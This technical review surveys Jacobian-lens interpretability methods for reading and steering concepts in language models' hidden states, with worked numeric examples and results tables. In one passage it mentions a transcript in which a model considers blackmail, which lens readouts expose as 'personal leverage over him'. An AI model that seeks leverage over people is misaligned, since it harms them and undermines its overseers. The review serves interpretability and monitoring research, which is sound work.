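The first two changes match Golden's detached Jacobian, but the R-lens leaves attention unchanged. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens shows it at layer 14. For Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. Its lead over the Jacobian lens grew with model size, and there was no lead in the smallest models.

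With these changes, the matrix is no longer the average derivative of the model, so the argument that J̄ᵀw is the steepest direction does not apply to the R-lens. The R-lens has to be justified by experiments instead. In one experiment, removing R-lens directions for an intermediate concept damaged the answers more than removing J-lens directions did, on nearly all the models tested.

### Reading with the lens

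To see what a hidden state contains, a researcher can compute lens(h) and read the top-ranked tokens. Once J̄ has been computed, this takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. At some positions and layers the top tokens make no sense, and the Anthropic researchers cannot tell whether these tokens are noise or reflect concepts that have no single-token name.

To follow one concept, such as "deception", a researcher can use that token's vector d as a probe without scoring the rest of the vocabulary. The score is either the inner product d · h with the activation h or the cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The two scores can rank tokens differently because J-lens vectors differ in length. For example, if h is (2, 2), the vector (3, 0) has an inner product of 6 with h, while (1, 1) has only 4, even though it points in the same direction as h. Their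 cosines with h are 0.71 and 1, which reverses the order.

Neither score measures how much of a direction the hidden state contains, because the directions overlap. A state that points strongly towards "Spanish" may also score well on "Spain" and "Mexican". To get a less repetitive list, the Anthropic researchers look for a few J-lens vectors that together reconstruct as much of h as possible. This is the basis of what they call the J-space.

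### Writing with the lens

**Steering** adds a multiple of a token's vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

Murphy and Brostow scale d to the median length of the hidden states at that layer, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical hidden state. This is much larger than the tiny changes a derivative describes. The first-order theory also predicts side effects on other tokens. The score of a token with vector d₂ should change in proportion to d₂ · d, so steering towards "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Across 19 models, the predicted and measured side effects had an average correlation of 0.70.

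**Projecting out** removes the part of the hidden state that lies along d:

h′ = h − [(d · h) / (d · d)] d

If h is (5, 3) and d is (1, 1), the formula subtracts (4, 4) and leaves (1, −1), whose inner product with d is zero. The subtraction also unintentionally affects concepts whose directions overlap with d. For example, the inner product with the direction (1, 0) falls from 5 to 1.

**Swapping** exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the hidden state as it was. Let D be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source and target tokens. The pseudoinverse D⁺ gives the amount of each vector in h:

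c = D⁺h

The swap exchanges the two entries of c, which gives c′, and writes the difference back:

h′ = h + D(c′ − c)

A change from "spider" to "ant" shows how this works in three dimensions. Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. Suppose that the hidden state contains four parts of "spider", one part of "ant", and 7 in the third coordinate, which stands for everything else:

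h = 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (4.6, 0.8, 7)

The inner products are 4.6 for "spider" and 3.4 for "ant", but the pseudoinverse recovers the amounts c = (4, 1). Exchanging them gives c′ = (1, 4), so

h′ = (4.6, 0.8, 7) − 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.4, 3.2, 7)

The inner products are now 3.4 for "spider" and 4.6 for "ant", the reverse of their earlier values, and the third coordinate is still 7. If we had treated the inner products as the amounts, we would have moved only 1.2 units instead of 3, and "spider" would still have had the larger inner product, 4.12 to 3.88.

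The Anthropic researchers made this kind of swap inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. A swap has little effect if the hidden state contains similar amounts of the two concepts, or hardly any of either.

### Transposing and inverting

The Jacobian lens multiplies an output vector by the transpose of a matrix, whereas Chanin and colleagues multiply it by a low-rank inverse. Both operations produce a direction in hidden-state space, but the two directions can be very different.

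Suppose that J̄ multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, and that the target token's unembedding row is (1, 1). The transpose multiplies the row by the same factors, giving (2, 0.5), and the inverse divides by them, giving (0.5, 2). The cosine between these directions is 2/4.25, or 0.47. The table shows the effect of a step of length 1 along each direction. The last column is for a token whose unembedding row, (1, −1), is at right angles to the target's.

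| Method | Direction | Change in the output | Rise in the target token's score | Rise in the other token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | (2, 0.5) | (1.94, 0.12) | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| Inverse | (0.5, 2) | (0.49, 0.49) | 0.97 | 0 |

For a step of this size, the transpose gives the largest possible rise in the target's score, more than twice as much as the inverse. But it pushes mostly on the high-gain coordinate, so the score of a token at right angles to the target rises almost as much. The inverse is the right choice for producing a specific change in the output, here equal amounts in both coordinates, with the shortest possible step. It needs a longer step than the transpose to raise the target's score by the same amount, but it doesn't change the other token's score.

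Chanin and colleagues invert the relation map because they want the hidden state that it would turn into "England". The Anthropic researchers use the transpose because they want to measure how strongly a hidden state pushes towards a word.

Ostrow and colleagues write the J-lens vector in terms of the singular vectors of J̄, which makes the role of the gains explicit:

J̄ᵀw = σ₁(u₁ · w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ · w)v₂ + …

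The transpose weights each input direction vᵢ by its gain σᵢ and by how well its output direction uᵢ matches the token. This pulls all the J-lens vectors at a layer towards the few input directions with the largest gains. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens vectors occupy a low-rank subspace and are nearly orthogonal to the logit lens vectors for the same tokens. The inverse weights by 1/σᵢ instead, which emphasizes the directions with the smallest gains, so Chanin and colleagues discard the weakest ones.

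There is also a continuous range of options between the two. When Gong and colleagues carry a concept from one layer to another, they look for the hidden-state vector x that minimizes

‖J̄x − e‖² + λ‖x‖²

where e is the effect on the output that they want to reproduce and λ is a penalty on long vectors. The solution multiplies each direction by σ/(σ² + λ). As λ approaches zero, this becomes the inverse, and as λ grows it approaches the transpose in direction. In the example above, λ = 1 gives (0.4, 0.4), exactly halfway between the two.

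The transpose is the steepest direction only if we measure steps by their Euclidean length, a choice that Murphy and Brostow partly defend. In most language models, each block first divides the residual stream by a measure of its Euclidean length. Stretching one coordinate would make this division rescale each hidden state by a different factor, and no change to the later weights could compensate. They can compensate only for rotations and uniform scaling. The angles between J-lens vectors therefore don't depend on an arbitrary choice of units. This makes Euclidean length a natural measure, although two steps of equal length can still disturb the model by very different amounts.

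### Concepts that take more than one token

The Jacobian lens has vectors only for single tokens, and many concepts have no token of their own. In a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, the lens shows the fragments "black" and "ext", and the reader has to guess the rest. Many models also have one token per digit, so the lens has no vector for twenty-two, although the reviewer thinks a model doing arithmetic probably represents it as a single direction. The Anthropic researchers found that swaps fail mostly when the source token's vector is only weakly active, and they suggest that in some of these cases the model's representation of the concept does not match any single token.

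Averaging the lens scores of a word's tokens did not help with this problem in the Anthropic tests. Gong and colleagues note that a sum or average of token vectors would be the same for "black hole" and "hole black". Differentiating the probability of a whole phrase is also awkward, because the model gives a probability for the second token only once the first is in the text.

The Anthropic researchers therefore built a **template lens**. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages to get μ for the word, subtracted the average for the other words, μ₀, and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix:

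template = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ − μ₀)

Here Σ describes how the hidden states vary across the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference of means, corrected for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. Stein's lemma connects it to derivatives. If x follows a normal distribution, the average derivative of a function g(x) equals Σ⁻¹ times the average of g(x)(x − μ₀). When g is the probability that the word comes next, the average derivative is close to what the Jacobian lens measures, and the other expression is close to the template. However, hidden states do not follow a normal distribution. Ostrow and colleagues stress that a few entries of a hidden state can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

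On prompts with an unstated concept of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did well when the concept was one token long and got sharply worse as it grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens can also be used to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changes the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it skips to the answer to some extent, and its vocabulary must be chosen in advance.

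An **oracle lens** removes this last restriction by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn each phrase into a template vector. In the blackmail transcript, it produced "personal leverage over him". Gong and colleagues estimate that training for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

Their own method, **Concept Lens**, uses the frozen model to do most of this work:

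1. Read the hidden state with the Jacobian lens and take high-ranking tokens as possible first tokens of a phrase.
2. Give the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and let it complete the phrase. "Black" might become "black hole".
3. Put each candidate phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states an unrelated fact about Paris. Average the hidden states over the unrelated fact and subtract the usual background. The result is a vector for the phrase.
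4. Carry this vector to the layer under study with the penalized inverse described above.
5. Rank the phrases alongside ordinary tokens by how closely their effect on the output, according to J̄, matches that of the original hidden state.

To test whether step 3 preserves the meaning, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and checked whether each phrase vector was closest to the original word's J-lens vector among all 500. It was for 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the words, depending on the model. Using only the first fragment or the average of both worked for at most 66.8 per cent.

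They then wrote 2,400 prompts that each require an unstated concept several tokens long. The table shows, for five models, the percentage of prompts where the concept reached the top ten at any of the middle layers they examined. For the last two columns, they added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, so any miss came from the ranking.

| Model | Concept Lens (J-lens) | Concept Lens (R-lens) | Template lens | Concept Lens (J-lens), phrase supplied | Template lens, phrase supplied |
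|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 80.8 |

Concept Lens fails mainly because the right phrase isn't among its candidates. The template lens has the same problem, since its list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7 per cent of the targets. When both methods have the right phrase, they rank it about equally well on the two largest models, so Concept Lens leads there because its candidates include the right phrase more often. It is also faster and cheaper to set up. On Qwen3.6 27B, calibration for all 52 layers took 0.1 hours on an A100, compared with 20 to 30 hours and at least $1,500 in fees for the template lens.

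The model sees the original prompt when it proposes candidate phrases, so a correct phrase could come from the text rather than the hidden state. To check this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and substituted the hidden state from a different prompt. The ranking shifted towards that prompt's concept. They add that nobody can be sure the model represents the intended concept, since it might reach the answer without it.

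These extensions address the objection, but their phrase vectors are not guaranteed to be the steepest direction for anything. All of them build the vectors from hidden states recorded on chosen texts, as a difference of means does, and Concept Lens uses the Jacobian only to carry and compare them. The case that a phrase vector is more than a label therefore rests on interventions. When Gong and colleagues swapped one phrase for another using J-lens versions of their vectors, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it in 15.7 to 59.0 per cent of trials, depending on the model, compared with 1.4 to 9.8 per cent for template vectors.

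## Combining derivatives across tokens and prompts

The Jacobian lens takes a plain average of its derivatives, and combining them differently can give a different direction. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and we want a direction for the token "France". In one prompt, the derivative of the token's score is (3, 1), so a small step along the first coordinate raises the score three times as much as the same step along the second. In another prompt, the derivative is (−3, 1). The mean is (0, 1), which points along the second coordinate.

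We could instead average outer products. The outer product of a vector g with itself, ggᵀ, is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in g. For (3, 1) it has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1), and for (−3, 1) it has rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1). Their average has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). The leading eigenvector of this matrix, the direction it stretches most, is (1, 0). This is at right angles to (0, 1), the direction we get by averaging the vectors themselves.

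A step along (0, 1) raises the score by the same amount in both prompts, so the mean gives the better direction for steering towards "France" in an unknown prompt. A step along (1, 0) has three times the effect, but it raises the score in one prompt and lowers it in the other. The outer product is better for finding which parts of the hidden state the score depends on, because the first coordinate cancels in the mean even though it has the larger effect in each prompt.

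A short identity connects the two rules. If ḡ is the mean derivative, then

average of ggᵀ = ḡḡᵀ + covariance of g

In the example, the 1 in the bottom right corner comes from the mean, and the 9 in the top left comes from the variation between prompts. The rules agree when the derivatives barely change from prompt to prompt. Outer products also lose the sign, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same outer product. A researcher therefore needs other information to decide which of the two opposite directions adds the concept.

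### What each average discards

Researchers average over four things, and each average loses something different.

| Averaged over | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Source positions | The effect that a change has wherever it occurs in a text | Differences between kinds of token, such as names and punctuation |
| Target positions | Effects that push the same way at many later tokens | How far ahead an effect appears, and effects that keep changing sign |
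| Prompts | The effect that most contexts share | The use that one text makes of a concept |
| Examples of a relation | What the model does for every subject | What is particular to one subject |

Averaging derivatives over a narrower set of prompts gives a more specific map. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight examples of a relation, which all ask the same question, so their map is specific to that question. The Jacobian lens averages over a thousand passages that have no question in common, so its map is not specific to any one question.

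The average over positions also depends on how much weight each position gets. In a 128-token passage, the first position can affect 128 target positions (including its own), while the last can affect only its own. Summing over targets and then averaging over sources, as Murphy and Brostow do, gives every source-target pair the same weight, so the first position counts 128 times as much as the last. Averaging over each source's targets first would give every source position the same weight and emphasize short-range effects more.

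In a model that also takes images, a picture can fill many more positions than the question about it, so a plain mean would mostly reflect the picture. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) corrects for this with a variant called the L-Lens, which sorts the source positions into image tokens, text tokens and the prompt template's formatting tokens, and balances the three groups in the average. The L-Lens counts only effects on text positions. A second variant, the V-Lens, differentiates back through the whole language model to the image encoder and averages over all image patches equally. It doesn't exclude effects on earlier positions, because the patches and the words belong to separate sequences.

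### Outer products and recursive feature machines

The best-known use of outer products for concept directions is the recursive feature machine. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, developed a scalable way of extracting concept directions. The journal *Science* published the work in February 2026, as MIT News reported. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, describe the algorithm in detail and improve the way it chooses its data. It has five steps:

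1. Run the language model on prompts that start with an instruction evoking the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and on prompts without it. Record a hidden state x from each, and label it 1 or 0.
2. Train a predictor f to estimate the label from the hidden state. The predictor is a kernel regression, which bases its estimate for a new state mainly on the labels of nearby training states.
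3. Differentiate f at every training state and average the outer products of the derivatives. This gives a matrix M.
4. Redefine the distance between two states x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), so that differences count for more along directions to which the predictor was sensitive. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Take the leading eigenvector of the final M as the concept direction. Choose its sign so that states further along it tend to have higher labels.

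The method differentiates the predictor f, which maps a hidden state to a label without running the language model's remaining layers. M therefore describes how the labels vary with the hidden states in the chosen prompts, which is the same kind of information as a difference of means. Only steering experiments can show whether the direction affects what the model writes.

The outer products matter only because the predictor f is nonlinear. If f were linear, with f(x) = w · x, its derivative would be w at every state, M would be wwᵀ, and the leading eigenvector would be w, so the method would reduce to ordinary linear regression.

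Davarmanesh and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on 512 concepts covering fears, places someone loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods. For each concept they used 400 statements, half with the evoking instruction. They added the resulting directions to nearly every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the steered model five questions. GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed the concept. The table gives the average score in per cent.

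| Method | Same token at every layer | Token chosen by attention | Token chosen by attention, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Difference of means | 42.1 | 74.4 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 40.9 | 73.8 | – |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 | – |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |

In the first column, the hidden states come from the token that Beaglehole and colleagues used, near the end of the prompt. In the second, the researchers use the token that attends most to the evoking instruction at each layer. In the third, they also replace the label 1 with that token's attention to the instruction in each prompt, reasoning that the instruction matters more for some statements than for others. There is no obvious way to use such graded labels in a difference of means.

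The recursive feature machine did best in every column, but it beat the difference of means by only 7 points in the first and 4 in the second. Choosing the token by attention added 29 points to the recursive feature machine's score and 32 to that of the difference of means, so the choice of hidden states mattered much more than the outer products. Graded labels raised linear regression's score by 33 points, about twice as much as they raised the recursive feature machine's.

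These scores are generous because the researchers tried several steering strengths for each question and counted the best answer. The benefit of graded labels also depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 70B, graded labels lowered the recursive feature machine's score from 83.0 to 72.5 per cent, and they did equally well only when the researchers tripled the data.

We could instead average outer products of the language model's own derivatives, using the derivative of one token's score in each prompt. This average would show which directions the score depends on, including those whose effect changes sign between prompts. However, outer products are quadratic in the derivative, so each token would need its own average, whereas the Jacobian lens uses one averaged matrix for the whole vocabulary.

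### The mean Jacobian as a regression slope

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examine what a mean of Jacobians approximates. A curved function can be summarized by its average slope over the data or by the slope of the least-squares line fitted to its values. These two slopes usually differ, but they are equal if the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

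The proof takes a few lines in one dimension. Let the input h have density p, mean μ and variance σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

average of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh

This requires f(h)p(h) to vanish at both ends, which it does unless f grows extremely fast. For a normal distribution, p′(h) = −(h − μ)p(h)/σ². Substituting this gives

average of f′(h) = average of f(h)(h − μ) / σ² = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

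The right-hand side is the formula for the least-squares slope. For vectors, the same argument shows that the mean Jacobian equals Cov(f(h), h)Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This result, Stein's lemma, also connects the template lens to derivatives.

If the distribution is not normal, we can write the derivative of log p(h) as its normal value, −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), plus a remainder r(h). The same steps then give the exact difference between the least-squares slope W* and the mean Jacobian J̄:

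W* − J̄ = average of (f(h) − average f) r(h)ᵀ

The difference is zero if the hidden states are normally distributed, because r is then zero. It is also zero if f is a straight line, because its slope is the same everywhere. The difference can therefore be nonzero only if f is curved and the hidden states are not normally distributed.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are not normal. Without normality, the average slope and the least-squares slope can differ widely. For f(h) = h³, both slopes are 3 if h follows a standard normal distribution. If one input in ten comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the average slope rises to 10.2 and the least-squares slope to 55.9. The least-squares slope rises more because regression gives great weight to the few distant points, while the average slope weights the derivative at every point equally.

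Yan and colleagues include the remainder in their formula, so the disagreement is about its size. At each layer of Qwen3-8B, they estimated the error that no linear approximation can remove and, separately, the error due to non-normal hidden states. Both fell as the source layer approached the target, as did the total measured error. They think this explains why the Jacobian lens gives unreadable output in early layers.

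The trend only weakly supports that explanation, because any linear approximation should improve when it has fewer layers to approximate. The way the researchers combine the errors is also flawed, because they add the squared output error to the squared difference between the slopes, and these have different units. They should first weight the difference between the slopes by the covariance of the hidden states, because an error in the slope causes more output error along directions in which the states vary a lot.

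The argument also treats the last hidden states as a function of one hidden state h, although they depend on the states at other positions too. The Anthropic researchers mention this complication when they use the lemma to justify their template lens. For example, suppose the output is a + b, where a and b are numbers at two positions, normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The derivative with respect to a is 1, but regressing the output on a alone gives a slope of 1.8, because b tends to increase with a.

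The equality holds again if the regression includes the hidden states at all positions. A tuned lens uses only one hidden state, so its fitted map would differ from the mean Jacobian even if every hidden state were normally distributed. This supports the view that a fitted map, unlike a derivative, picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept.

### A few position pairs supply most of the derivative

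The mean Jacobian gives every pair of positions the same weight, but the pairs differ greatly in the size of their Jacobians. Yan and colleagues measure this with what they call the Jacobian energy of a source position t and a target position s:

E(t, s) = ‖∂zₛ/∂hₜ‖²

On Qwen3-8B, the total energy fell with depth, since a change in an early layer passes through more computation and can have a larger effect. At every layer, a small fraction of the pairs held most of the energy, and the concentration increased with depth. These few pairs therefore mostly determine a mean over all pairs.

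The researchers plotted the 400 strongest pairs at each layer, about 13 per cent of the total, and saw two patterns. Many pairs had the same or nearly the same source and target position, especially in later layers. These Jacobians mainly concern the next token, and the researchers call them "short horizons". Other pairs lay along straight lines in the plot, because some source positions affected many later ones and some target positions were sensitive to many earlier ones. They call these "sparse concepts".

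They then built lenses from selected pairs only. They used the same 200 text passages for every lens and tested each one on the Anthropic researchers' six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the end of the model, at which the lens's top token is the true next token. The concept score is the number of layer-position combinations at which the intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

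| Position pairs used | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 0.98 | 18.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest 20 per cent raised the concept score by 18 per cent. The score rose on five of the six tasks. On arithmetic with several operations, for example, it rose from 12.8 to 17.4. On two-step factual questions, it fell from 16.6 to 16.4, and keeping only the strongest 10 per cent lowered it to 15.8.

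The evidence for filtering is limited. It comes from one model, without error bars, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. They compared the fractions on the same tasks they used to report the gain. The concept score counts cells in a grid, so it rises when a concept stays visible for more layers, even if the lens finds it in no more prompts.

Removing the same-position pairs lowered both scores, although Yan and colleagues had expected it to leave a lens specialized in concepts. A lens built from the same-position pairs alone kept 91 per cent of the full lens's concept score, so most of what the lens recovers on these tasks doesn't require any effect on later tokens.

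### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues describe which directions survive the averaging. They start from the gain of the mean Jacobian along a direction v, ‖J̄v‖, which is the length of the output change that J̄ predicts for a step of length 1. They split it into three factors:

gain = magnitude × coherence across later positions × coherence across prompts

Let K be the Jacobian from one source position to one later position.

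- The **magnitude** is the average length of Kv over all prompts, source positions and later positions. It ignores the direction in which the output changes.
- To get the **coherence across later positions**, average K over the later positions for each source, take the length of the response to v, average these lengths, and divide by the magnitude. The result is 1 if v has the same effect at every later position and 0 if the effects cancel out.
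- The **coherence across prompts** is the gain divided by the average length from the previous step. It is 1 if v has the same effect in every context.

The denominators cancel, so the formula holds for any collection of Jacobians. It is useful because it shows why a direction has a large or small gain. The table has three directions, two prompts and two later tokens, with the output reduced to one number.

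| Direction | Effects in prompt 1 | Effects in prompt 2 | Magnitude | Coherence across positions | Coherence across prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Direction B has three times the magnitude of A but the same gain, because B's effect changes sign from one token to the next. Direction C disappears, like the first coordinate in the "France" example.

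Averaging can work even if the directions vary somewhat between contexts. Ostrow and colleagues treat each Jacobian as having a part that all contexts share and a part specific to its own context. They measure the overlap between the specific parts of different contexts with a number η between 0 and 1. On their assumptions, what remains of the specific parts after averaging has a gain of at most √η times the largest shared gain, or at most a tenth of it if η is 0.01. Averaging is guaranteed to recover the leading shared directions only if their gains are well separated from each other and from the gain of this remainder.

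The theory suggests that the lens favours information that stays relevant over many tokens, such as a document's topic, over information that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain an Anthropic result in which words for a subject appeared in the lens when Claude was told to concentrate on that subject while working on another task. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result and did not test it on a large model.

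They also prove that a direction's gain doesn't depend on how much the hidden states vary along it. Even if the hidden states varied very little along direction A and widely along direction C, the lens would keep A and discard C. A method that looks for the largest variation, such as principal component analysis, would do the reverse.

#### Single Jacobians and their mean

Averaging can change a Jacobian's stable rank as well as its direction. If the gains along two fixed directions are (3, 1) in one prompt and (1, 3) in another, each matrix has a stable rank of 1.11, but their mean has gains of (2, 2) and a stable rank of 2. With the gains of (3, 1) and (−3, 1) from the start of the section, averaging lowers the stable rank from 1.11 to 1. The stable rank of a mean Jacobian therefore doesn't show how many directions matter in a single prompt.

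Ostrow and colleagues compared the mean Jacobian with individual Jacobians in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They ran 96 prompts from 16 data sets, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes, through each model. For each model they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer at the next token's position. They then plotted the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, and the matching singular vectors, in two dimensions. The mean Jacobian differed from the individual ones in its singular values and in its input and output directions.

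This shows that the mean is not a typical Jacobian, but we can't tell from a two-dimensional plot how much worse it is at predicting a change in a particular prompt. The comparison also covers only effects on the next token, while the lens sums effects over the current token and all later ones.

#### Tests on small models

To test whether the lens ranks directions by the three factors, Ostrow and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of tokens generated from three hidden variables, each of which moves around a ring of possible states. Most tokens reveal nothing, but about one in five reveals the current states. To predict the next token, a model has to remember the states it last saw and work out how they have changed since. The transformers had two layers and a width of 128, with eight random seeds for each task. Ostrow and colleagues compared them with the Bayes filter, the optimal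 predictor, for which all three factors can be calculated exactly.

Each task varied one factor.

- For the magnitude, they varied the probability that a variable continues as before instead of jumping to a random state. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give predicted magnitudes of 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50. The leading directions of the lens matched the three variables in this order for all the seeds.
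- For coherence across positions, they varied how far a variable moves around its ring with each token. Standing still gives a coherence of 1, a quarter turn gives 0.35, and a half turn gives 0.24. The order was right for every seed at the first of the two layers that they examined and for all but one at the second.
- For coherence across prompts, they added a key that says whether the next revealed state is inverted. The transformers again ranked the variables in the predicted order, but the results were noisier, and several lens directions corresponded to the key itself or to whether a token revealed the states.

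In the last task, the variable with a completely random key should have had a coherence of 0 across prompts, but its coherence in the transformers was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards representations that work the same way in every context.

The theory also predicts when two variables will swap places in the ranking. The researchers trained 220 transformers with one still variable and one rotating variable, varying how persistent the still one was. The swap occurred within about 0.07 of the predicted persistence, above it at one layer and below it at the other. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter.

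These tests support the theory's ranking of directions in transformers, but not its values for the three factors. The researchers note that the tasks were easy to learn and that they studied only toy models. The theory also averages from the next token onwards, whereas the Anthropic lens includes the current token. Yan and colleagues found that the current token's Jacobians alone produced most of the lens's concept score on Qwen3-8B, so the theory leaves out a part of the lens that is important in practice.

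#### Lenses tuned to a frequency

An average over later positions cancels effects that keep changing sign, but a different weighting can recover them. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the Jacobian to the position τ tokens ahead by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, where the researcher chooses the frequency ω. At ω = 0, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary average. At ω = π, the weights alternate between −1 and +1. For direction A in the table, the weighted effects are −1 and 1, which average to 0. For direction B, they are −4 and −2, which average to −3. The lens at ω = π therefore removes A and gives B a gain of 3.

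In the toy tasks, each choice of ω favoured the variables that rotated at a matching speed. The researchers suggest that such lenses could separate fast-changing information, such as syntax, from slower information in real language models, but they have not yet tried this.

### How much the choices matter in practice

The theory leaves many choices open. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers varied these choices on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each version on how well it recovered the known intermediate concepts and on how much the model's output changed when they removed the concept's direction.

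Besides the variant that freezes the attention pattern, two variants restrict the target positions. A present-only lens keeps only a hidden state's effect on its own position, and a future-only lens keeps only its effects on later positions. Another variant combines the prompts with a median instead of a mean. The versions performed fairly similarly. The version that used the mean and the usual target, the second-to-last layer, was slightly better than the others at recovering concepts.

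The researchers tried the median because the Jacobians of some prompts are far larger than the rest. If a matrix entry is 1 for four prompts and 96 for a fifth, its mean is 20 and its median is 1. But an exact median can't be computed from a running total, so for Llama 3.2 3B it would require storing a thousand matrices, or about 38 GB, for each layer. The median of a sum also differs from the sum of the medians, so a token's direction would depend on whether we take the median before or after multiplying by its unembedding row.

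The Anthropic researchers also tried skipping the first several tokens of each passage, skipping positions where the next token was punctuation or another symbol, and restricting the kind of text, but none of these meaningfully improved on the default. They considered excluding prompts with unusually large Jacobians, which is nearly the opposite of the filter that Yan and colleagues recommend. Without a test of both filters on the same model, it isn't clear whether the largest Jacobians are mainly signal or mainly noise.

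The number of prompts affects the amount of computation more than any other choice. The Anthropic researchers varied it from 1 to 1,000. With ten prompts, the Jacobian lens already did better than the logit and tuned lenses, and more prompts brought modest improvements. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty in language models, notes that the suggested number in the reference code is about a hundred. Murphy and Brostow used 256 passages for most of their models and 128 for the largest.

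Ten prompts may be too few for directions whose effects are strong but inconsistent. In the "France" example, suppose the first coordinate of the derivative is 3 or −3 at random in each prompt and the second is always 1. After ten prompts, the first coordinate of the mean is typically about 0.95 in size, nearly as large as the second. After a hundred prompts it is about 0.3, and after a thousand about 0.09. A noisy direction may be good enough for listing likely words, but steering with it also adds the noise to the hidden state.

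## From single directions to subspaces

The methods described so far produce one vector for each concept or token. A single vector cannot represent a concept that takes two dimensions, such as the days of the week, and a list of separate vectors doesn't show how much of a hidden state they account for together. Researchers therefore also combine directions into low-dimensional sets in three main ways.

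| Method | Input | Output | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular vectors | One Jacobian | A few unnamed directions at right angles | Mixes concepts whose directions overlap |
| Span of concept vectors | A few named vectors | One fixed subspace | Includes directions that nobody chose |
| J-space | All the J-lens vectors at a layer | A short list of tokens with weights, different for each hidden state | Several lists can fit equally well |

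### Keeping the leading singular vectors

One way to extract a subspace is to compute the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian from a source layer to a target layer and keep the k input directions with the largest gains. The matrix built from these directions and their outputs is the closest rank-k matrix to the Jacobian, and its squared error is the sum of the squared gains left out. With gains of 10, 3 and 1, keeping two directions leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total of 110.

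The subspace can be well defined even when the individual vectors are not. If two gains both equal 2, their singular vectors span a fixed plane, but any two directions at right angles in that plane can serve as the singular vectors.

The leading directions also cost much less than the full Jacobian J, thanks to a procedure called block power iteration:

1. Start with k random directions at right angles to each other.
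2. Multiply each one by J and then by Jᵀ.
3. Make the results perpendicular again and scale them to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subspace stops changing, then separate the individual singular vectors inside it.

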